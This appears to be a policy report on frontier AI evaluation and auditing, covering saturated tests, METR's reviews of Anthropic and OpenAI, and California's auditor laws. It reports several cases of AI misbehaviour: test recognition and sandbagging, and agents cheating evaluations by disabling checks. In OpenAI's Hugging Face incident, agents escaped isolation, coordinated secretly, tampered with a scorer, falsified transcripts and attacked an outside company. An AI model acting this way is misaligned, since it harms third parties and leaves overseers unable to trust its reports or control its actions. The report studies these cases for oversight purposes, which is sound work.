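AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", where testers would keep increasing computing power until more of it no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. A standard could adopt this rule for any set of tasks, but following it could be expensive, and performance on some cyber tests was still rising at the highest limits AISI tried. Standard-setters could also tie the limit on computing power to the harm scenario. A government can afford far more computing power per attack than an amateur, so a score reached with 100 million tokens may matter for government attacks but not for amateur ones. The limit would have to rise as computing power gets cheaper.

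### Models outgrow the tests

A test becomes saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found high or very high saturation in 29. Those benchmarks mostly test general ability, but dangerous-capability tests have the same problem. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on one cyber benchmark, and Anthropic's models had passed most of the company's quick biology tests by February 2026.

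AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how a good test can become too easy as models improve. The cyber test set contained only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Without the limit, AISI couldn't calculate how long a task the models could handle. It keeps the limit partly to compare models over time, but acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do.

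Six tasks are also too few to rule out a dangerous capability with confidence. If a model failed all six, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks would still reach about 46%. Long tasks are hard to produce in large numbers because someone has to build each one and, ideally, pay experts to attempt it. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

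A saturated test still has some use. If a model gets every question right, the company can reasonably assume that it has the ability being tested and apply stronger safeguards. But the test can't show how far past the threshold the model is, or whether its successor is more dangerous. It also can't show that a new frontier model lacks the ability, because all new frontier models will score too highly.

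Comparing models with human experts helps to show when a test has reached this point. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. The experts had answered a harder version of one test, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, readers of the original report couldn't tell that the model was performing at about expert level.

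Secret tasks stay useful longer than public ones. NIST launched a voluntary testing program in 2026 that gives developers data their models haven't seen before, but Defense One (2026) reports that the program will start with image analysis in areas such as genomics and public safety, not with dangerous capabilities. But secrecy makes a test harder to criticize. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic's 33 private questions required simple facts or difficult planning. STREAM's compromise is to publish one example and let an independent body see whatever is too sensitive to release.

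### Models that recognize or exploit a test

Some AI models can recognize a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars could. They mention in their written reasoning that they seem to be in one, and recognizing the test can affect what they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research in which a model engaged in more covert misbehavior when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less when they added reasoning about being in a test.

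These experiments measured how a model behaves, whereas dangerous-capability tests measure what it can do. But a model that holds back during a capability test will look less capable than it is, and researchers don't have a reliable way to rule out that this has happened. The International Network advises testers to report any signs that a model recognized the test, but warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its output.

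Newer models may also reveal less in their reasoning. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports on a study by the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, which found that frontier models behave differently depending on who they think is asking. The average effects were small. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they recognized the person, but the newer ones no longer did.

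A standard can't prevent models from recognizing tests by specifying better questions, but it could require testers to use realistic settings and report signs that a model knew it was being tested. It could also require regulators not to rely on a low score alone when a model shows these signs. These requirements would make it harder to clear the most advanced models, whose scores are the hardest to trust.

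Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, searched the records of its past tests for cheating. They found models looking up the answers online, switching off the checks on their own code, and crashing a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. On most of the tests, less than 1% of the records showed cheating. On one internal cyber test, at least 4.8% of the records contained a success obtained by cheating, which is about as large as the margin of error in the 400-task example.

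Cheating can make a dangerous model look safer or a safe model look dangerous, depending on the task. Looking up an answer shows little about cyber skills, but crashing a server could itself be harmful. Hamin and Edelman recommend common rules for what a model may do on each benchmark, such as whether it can use the internet. A standard could easily include these rules and require testers to check their records for cheating.

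Testing without safeguards creates a further risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could fully test their cyber abilities. The models then got around the controls meant to isolate them. A standard that tells companies to switch off safeguards should also specify how to contain the model, which would be a tenth item for the list. Realistic tests often need more access to tools and networks, so making a test more informative can also make it less safe.

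### From a score to real harm

Even a perfectly run test measures only a proxy for harm. AISI's simulated attacks take place on small networks without active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI says its results don't show how well models would do against defended systems in the real world, and it plans to add active defenses to the simulations.

An average success rate can also understate the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. An updated version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's harder simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With a 30% success rate, the model would clearly pass under a rule with a 50% threshold. But if attempts are independent, an attacker who can make ten has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders. Standard-setters therefore have to decide whether to count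 a model's average performance or the best of several attempts, and the right choice again depends on the harm scenario.

The connection between test scores and real-world risk is weaker still in biology. A model can outscore experts on written questions about laboratory problems without being able to guide a novice through the physical work. Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task, would provide the most direct evidence, but Anthropic's long laboratory trial was inconclusive.

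Ziosi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the companies' safety frameworks, which often don't explain what a test result implies about the likelihood or severity of harm. Established risk-management standards in other fields explicitly require this explanation. A company could meet that requirement by publishing how it estimates risk from test scores, including its guesses about how many people would attempt an attack. Others could then challenge those guesses, which might be poor.

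*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) considers the argument that tests have always had flaws and only need to be a useful proxy. That standard is fair for tracking progress. AISI can say confidently that cyber abilities are improving quickly, even though no single estimate is precise. The standard is harder to accept for deciding whether to block a model, because a difference of a few percentage points might cost a company months of revenue or allow the release of a dangerous system.

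### Standardize now or wait?

The best argument for waiting is that a bad standard could be worse than none. A company could truthfully advertise that its model had passed an obsolete test, and a regulator might have no legal grounds to ask for more. Tests become obsolete quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend. ISO reviews its standards every five years, enough time for almost 13 doublings at the February rate. AISI doesn't offer its trend as a forecast, but even much slower progress would make a fixed set of tasks too easy.

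Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies and officials already base decisions on these tests. OpenAI slowed Astra and then released it within four weeks, relying heavily on its own test results. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Krywko notes that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Without common rules, each auditor will have to accept the company's methods or invent its own.

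Much of what company reports leave out doesn't require better science. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, among the most detailed at the time, against STREAM. Sixteen of the 23 criteria they summarized were at least partly met by one or more of the reports. No report gave an example question, full details of the elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Even OpenAI's o3 report, which did relatively well, at least partly met only 8 of the 22 criteria that applied to one of its biology tests.

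The reports came out before STREAM, so companies may have improved since. But any company that ran the tests already knew how many questions it had asked and which safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues point out that medicine adopted common guidelines for reporting clinical trials, which researchers can follow whatever drug they are testing. Similarly, reporting rules for AI tests would still apply if the tasks changed.

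Method standards go further by telling testers how to choose, run and check a test, but they leave its content open. NIST published a draft of this kind in August 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's goals. The organization decides what it needs to know before choosing what to measure. Corporate Compliance Insights sees this as an attempt to avoid the usual problem with such frameworks, in which "questions become checkboxes" and finishing the process can matter almost as much as understanding what it was meant to reveal.

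Under both approaches, a company could still clear a dangerous model with an easy test. Flexible tests also make it harder to compare companies.

A standard could limit this problem without keeping the same tasks permanently. It could require each company to state in advance which result would clear its model, and an outside body to agree that the test is hard enough. A public body could also keep a pool of secret tasks that every company must use, and replace them as models improve. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed updating the tests every quarter. When the tasks change, testers could run some models on both the old and new sets to keep the results roughly comparable.

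AISI's approach to computing power suggests a similar compromise. Testers can run a model once with a fixed computing limit, to compare it with other models, and again with a much higher limit, to find out what it can do. Only the second result should be grounds for clearing a model. Two runs cost more than one, but the companies that train frontier models can afford them. A regulator could accept cheaper tests from a small developer whose model is clearly far below the threshold.

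Cyber is probably the easiest area in which to introduce common test tasks, because a program can check whether an attack worked and testers can repeat it many times. In biology, a common standard would have to rely on written questions for now, with much more caution about what a low score proves. The drawback of starting with cyber is that models are outgrowing those tests particularly fast, so a public body would need a steady budget for building new ones.

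The pass rule is the hardest part to postpone, because a regulator can't act on a test without one. Using the upper end of the interval around a model's score would at least make uncertainty count against the developer. But as models approach the maximum score on these tests, nearly every new frontier model will fail under any cautious rule. The decision will then depend mainly on whether the model's safeguards are good enough, and the International Network's guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards.

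## What does an outside audit examine, and what have audits found?

When test scores can't show whether a model is safe, somebody also has to examine the company's safeguards, records and reasoning. People usually call this auditing, but it includes three quite different jobs:

| Job | Question | What the auditor needs | What a good result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing the model | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | The model itself, with its safeguards on and off | Whether the company would have acted on a bad result |
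| Checking compliance | Did the company do what its framework says? | Dated records, and staff who can explain them | Whether the framework demands enough |
| Judging adequacy | Are the framework and safeguards good enough to control the risk? | Test results, records and the company's full reasoning | Whether the reviewer's own judgment is right |

These jobs require different expertise. A virologist can test what a model knows about viruses without knowing anything about the company. A compliance reviewer mostly reconstructs who decided what and when, and must interpret vague promises before judging whether the company kept them. Someone who judges adequacy must know enough to disagree with the company's experts.

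*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining all three. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it. For example, the model mainly responsible for OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit of OpenAI's products would have missed it.

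### From scope to follow-up

An audit starts with an agreement on scope, meaning which models, dates and risks the auditor will examine. A badly chosen scope can make the rest of the audit pointless. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US group that works on technology and civil rights, discusses this problem in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. CDT worries that audits of AI systems could go wrong in similar ways, by missing the most important causes of risk, leaving out the harms that affect people most, or protecting AI companies more than the public. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust the scope when something unexpected turns up.

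The auditor also needs criteria. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would undermine the people using it, judged Anthropic's report by criteria that included whether it gave adequate information and whether its analysis was rigorous. These criteria are suited to judging an argument, whereas a compliance review would need something more like a checklist that matches each promise in the framework to the evidence that would show whether the company had kept it.

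Brundage and colleagues say auditors may want to examine the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that interviews matter most. He thinks an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them is no better off than one with nothing.

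The auditor then runs tests, checks the company's tests, or does both. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has already picked. Otherwise the company can steer the audit toward whatever it does well.

Before publication, the company normally reads a draft and disputes what it thinks is wrong. This is reasonable, because outsiders make mistakes about systems they have known for only a few days, but it also gives the company a chance to soften the conclusions. An auditor can guard against this by publicly stating what changed after the company's review, as METR and its clients now often do for redactions.

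Finally, somebody has to check whether the company fixed the problems, and the auditor has to decide how long the findings remain valid. Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically once those assumptions stop being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

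### What the assurance levels mean

An auditor who spent a week reading documents and one who spent months inside the company can both report that they found no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence each audit deserves.

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. At this end of the scale, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system.
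- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors can draw broader conclusions about risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction. Auditors take less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, risks and internal processes.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

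Brundage and colleagues think frontier developers in general should start with AAL-1, and the leading ones should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organizational reasons.

Audits at the levels available today, AAL-1 and AAL-2, therefore can't settle whether a company is telling the truth. A determined company could still mislead its auditor, although deceiving a skilled outsider as well as the public would be harder and probably riskier than deceiving the public alone.

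The levels describe how far an auditor depends on the company. They are less informative about the risk that an AI model may itself tamper with the evidence, a risk that has become more pressing since January 2026. An honest company could hand over records that its own models had altered, a possibility METR had to consider at OpenAI.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

On July 29, 2026, METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

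The team answered seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI chose the dates and added the last question, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and a later stage in which the agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

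So this investigation examined how models behaved, and couldn't show whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework or whether the framework was adequate. An air-accident investigator would normally expect to look into all of this.

Within those limits, the team found that AI agents stuck on impossible tasks had begun looking for ways to cheat. The tasks came from ExploitGym, a test OpenAI had been running in which agents try to break into programs using a specified flaw. Its developers estimate that about 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

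About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, mostly on how to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how the scorer worked. They recognized that this was outside their task, but went along because they thought the information would help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

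The agents also learned to falsify the transcripts of their work, which they wrongly believed the scorer would read. They developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it couldn't rule out having missed less obvious ones.

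### How much could METR verify?

METR depended on OpenAI for its data. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated. On the first two visits it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. The investigators called this a limitation in their drafts, and OpenAI responded by inviting them back and supplying a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

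The extra visits improved METR's account. Until the third one, for example, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of the agents' project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually the one that did the most to organize the others. If METR had stopped after the two days originally planned, it would have published a worse account and might not have known it.

METR also checked whether the larger set was complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. A compliance reviewer could sample a company's published test results in the same way.

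This method works only if at least one set of records is trustworthy. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign of redaction.

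The amount of material was another problem. Reading 70,000 messages at one a minute would take a person about 1,170 hours, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR took no fee. (Whether free credits create a conflict of interest belongs with the wider question of who pays auditors.)

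GPT-5.6 Sol was an uncomfortable choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

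They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledged that this affected some of their editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their main conclusions, but any auditor, however honest, will face the same pressure if it needs a company's permission to come back.

OpenAI also published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in which it says it brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings. METR did not see that account before publication or confirm its claims, so the two reports together shouldn't count as an outside audit of OpenAI's response.

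### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk several times, so we can see how the conclusions changed with better access. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report arguing that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

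Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. This doesn't mean the risk was high, but a company whose framework depends on such arguments can't rely on one that a careful reader finds inadequate.

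The next report, in August 2026, dealt with misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, roughly, that the company's models probably can't do much serious harm in secret, that they are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if they did. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low.

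Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

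This result is much less reassuring than "METR agrees that the risk is low" suggests. If Anthropic's models were safe mostly because of what they couldn't do, the conclusion gets weaker as models become more capable. The conclusion was already three months old when METR published it.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, so they could find weaknesses in the argument but had little chance of catching a false factual claim. Still, the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

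### What closer access added

On October 15, Anthropic announced a deeper arrangement. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. This includes company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings, but it can't veto publication, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

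On November 5, METR published two results of a high-access assessment. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers saw a private version of the August report and extensive other data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

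The disagreement is partly about whether AI had roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, which is one way to reach this threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's findings, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic added there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall," though it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

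A reader of the public report could easily have concluded that Anthropic was safely below the threshold, when its own staff thought the company might have crossed it. The public statement wasn't false, and a compliance reviewer might have accepted it. METR found the discrepancy because it could compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. Any audit could include this comparison, which doesn't require a perfect dangerous-capability test.

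But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Outsiders can't judge which interpretation is best without seeing the evidence, so they have to decide how much to trust METR.

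### What other assessments have turned up

Preparing for an audit can expose a problem before the auditor examines anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that it had missed in its search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident found in that set, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

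Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It deserves credit for publishing this, but it found the fourth incident only because an outsider was going to see the records. The case also suggests that outside testers don't always make testing safer. The same evaluation partner had built all four tests, and a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet while Claude was told it was in a simulation.

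METR's pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, came closer to a common standard. METR examined the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control. All four companies took part from February 16 to March 16, which gives a better basis for comparison than separate audits in which each company negotiates its own questions and dates.

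These cases are encouraging about what skilled outsiders can discover, but METR's work has mostly concerned how models behave and whether companies' arguments about risk are convincing. None of these assessments went through a safety framework's promises to check whether the company had kept each one. Illinois will require that kind of check from 2028, and Anthropic already commissions one about once a year. It is too early to assume that auditors who are good at assessing model behavior and risk arguments will also be good at checking whether companies keep their promises.

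### Can auditors see enough without leaking secrets?

Companies have two reasonable worries about giving outside auditors access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards. A competitor who learned how a company trains its models could catch up faster, which might be bad for safety as well as for the company.

The worry about weights is easier to answer, because auditors rarely need their own copy. They can run the model on the company's computers, as customers do, and even study its inner workings there. METR's team at OpenAI worked on the premises with data OpenAI gave them. Auditors with employee-like access do increase the number of insiders who might steal something, and Anthropic's 2025 security standard explicitly didn't cover sophisticated insiders. But half a dozen auditors add little to the staff of a large company, which can monitor them as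 it monitors its employees.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because an auditor can't forget what it learns. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers.

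They also suggest having an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive for the auditor to see. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason for caution. When a summary seemed wrong, METR's investigators could go back to the original transcripts, which an auditor who saw only the summary couldn't do.

In practice, the more difficult conflict has been over what auditors can publish:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | The company's control over publication | What the company removed |
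| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the scope and terms in outline | Some figures, some details of how it trained and used the model, and all but 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review | Nothing |
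| AI research assessment, November | The private Risk Report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review for which METR had seen the least, and a great deal from the one for which it had seen the most. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from honest redactions, since an auditor with deeper access learns more that is worth protecting. Anthropic says the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," and it has promised not to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same explanation.

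Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". METR has the right to disclose whether its conclusions depended on redacted material, so a company can't quietly remove the basis for a finding. But anyone else who wanted to check the finding would need the full text. Brundage and colleagues propose giving it to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while Illinois officials will get only the redacted version.

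Edwards and Chiodo also think that auditors who work alongside employees will find it hard to criticize them. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff and gradually become their friends. METR's November finding on the early-warning threshold suggests that this hadn't happened after a few weeks, but it might take years. Rotating the auditors would be a simple precaution.

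### Are there enough auditors?

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. No auditor is close to meeting that standard. A less demanding approach would be to staff each audit according to what it examines. For example, a review of whether a company ran its tests on time needs mostly people who are good with records, and only a few who understand the tests.

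The number of companies is also small. If ten frontier developers each needed a permanent team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, the audits would take 60 people, which is difficult but not unrealistic for an industry this rich. The main difficulty would be hiring them, because they would need much the same skills as the companies' own researchers, and the companies can usually pay more. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors who lack some of the necessary expertise subcontract or form consortia.

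For now, AI tools let a small team audit more material, though with less certainty about each part of it. METR thinks it couldn't have investigated the Hugging Face incident in the time available without them. But it had to defer to the tools' analysis more than it wanted to, and it believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their mistakes.

The shortage also makes outside auditing depend heavily on METR, which has assessed Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly and is taking part in OpenAI's new pilot. If METR's methods miss something, few other organizations have seen enough to notice. Both companies have started to bring in more assessors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

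## Who decides which auditors are qualified?

Anthropic itself chose METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and no official body had to confirm that they were competent. OpenAI picked its assessors the same way. This is tolerable while a few well-known organizations do most of the assessments. It becomes a problem once a law requires audits, because a company can then look for the least demanding firm that counts as an auditor.

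### How accreditation works

Other industries deal with this through accreditation. A customer who sees a safety certificate on a factory wall usually knows nothing about the firm that issued it, so an accreditor finds out whether that firm is any good. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A certifier applies for recognition in a particular area, such as one management standard or one type of laboratory test.
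2. The accreditor's assessors read the certifier's procedures and past files, check its staff's qualifications and its rules on conflicts of interest, and watch its auditors at work with a client.
3. If the assessors are satisfied, the accreditor recognizes the certifier for that area only.
4. The accreditor comes back at regular intervals. If the certifier's work gets worse, the accreditor can suspend the recognition, narrow it or withdraw it.

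Each EU country has a single national accreditor. The UK government also recognizes just one, UKAS, while the United States has several, including the nonprofit ANAB. Accreditors from different countries inspect one another and agree to accept each other's decisions, so a certificate from Germany can count in Japan.

This system already covers a small part of AI. A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and in 2025 ISO and IEC published extra requirements for the firms that issue those certificates. But an accredited firm may not know how to test a model's knowledge of virology or find a flaw in an argument about sabotage.

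Laboratory accreditation is closer to what dangerous-capability testing needs. Laboratories commonly have to take proficiency tests, in which several of them analyze identical samples and an organizer compares the results. AI auditors could be tested in a similar way. An organizer could give every applicant the same model with a hidden dangerous ability, or the same company records with one test missing, and see who finds the problem. The auditors wouldn't have to agree on a method. Somebody would have to keep building new cases, though, because each one is useless once the answer gets out.

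Accreditors normally check whether a certifier can correctly apply an existing standard. There is no agreed standard for what a frontier AI capability test should contain, so whoever approves the auditors must also decide which methods are sound.

### How California's SB 813 shrank

California's legislators tried several ways of dividing up that job. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows how much they changed:

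| Version | Who approves the private bodies | What those bodies do | Effect of their work in a lawsuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First AI version | Attorney General | Certify models and applications | A certificate is a defense to liability |
| Next version | Attorney General | The same | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care |
| Commission version, mid-2026 | A new state commission | Judge systems against the commission's advanced safety standards | An audit is relevant but not conclusive (added in July) |
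| Law signed September 9, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess the risks of AI systems | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

In the early versions, each private body would have submitted a plan for keeping risks acceptable, including those from cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. If the Attorney General approved the plan, the body could have certified models for three years at a time against requirements it wrote itself.

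Under the bill's first AI version, a developer could have defeated a claim by proving that its model was certified when the injury happened. Legislators then weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, so the court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The presumption might have changed the outcome of few negligence cases, because people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway.

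By June 2026, the bill called for a seven-member state commission to write standards. A minimum standard would cover compliance with California law, and an advanced one would identify systems that went well beyond it. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would judge systems against the advanced standard. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of this version, describes them as "effectively super-auditors".

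The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the commission because it could update standards without waiting for a new law. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could have enough expertise in health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. This was a good objection to a commission for all of AI, though it would be weaker against one for frontier models only. Legislators removed the commission and both standards on August 24.

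The remaining provisions mostly set out a plan for approving auditors. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the application requirements, the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has expert staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Grounds for removal include misrepresentation, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

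The agency has to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The companies will therefore have some influence over what their own auditors need to know.

No developer has to hire an IVO. The law also sets no deadline for the agency to designate the first one, so California could meet every deadline in the law and still have no IVOs in early 2028.

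If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", whatever the auditor concluded. The developer might present the audit as a sign of care, while the injured person might point to a warning in the auditor's report that the developer ignored.

### A registry is not a test of competence

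Governor Newsom signed a companion bill, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), on the same day. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and provides its contact details, its credentials, a description of its services and its standard operating procedure. It doesn't have to pass an exam, and the agency doesn't have to approve the procedure. Most of the law's requirements apply to how registered auditors work:

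- The people on an audit must between them have the expertise it needs.
- An auditor can't review its own work, or assign someone who worked on the same subject for the client in the previous 12 months.
- The auditor's report must describe any important evidence that the auditor couldn't get.
- The auditor must keep its supporting records for at least 10 years.

Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law doesn't require routine inspections like those accreditors carry out, and a poor auditor with satisfied clients might never attract a complaint.

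Legislators also loosened a rule on auditors going to work for their clients. An earlier version barred this within 12 months of an audit. The final law only bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit.

Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting AB 1405's requirements on independence and, for the most part, on reports. The California Board of Accountancy handles complaints against them. This approach makes sense for independence, because accountants have detailed rules about it, but it is less convincing for expertise. Although professional standards require accountants to be competent at the work they accept, an accounting license is not evidence that someone can assess a frontier model.

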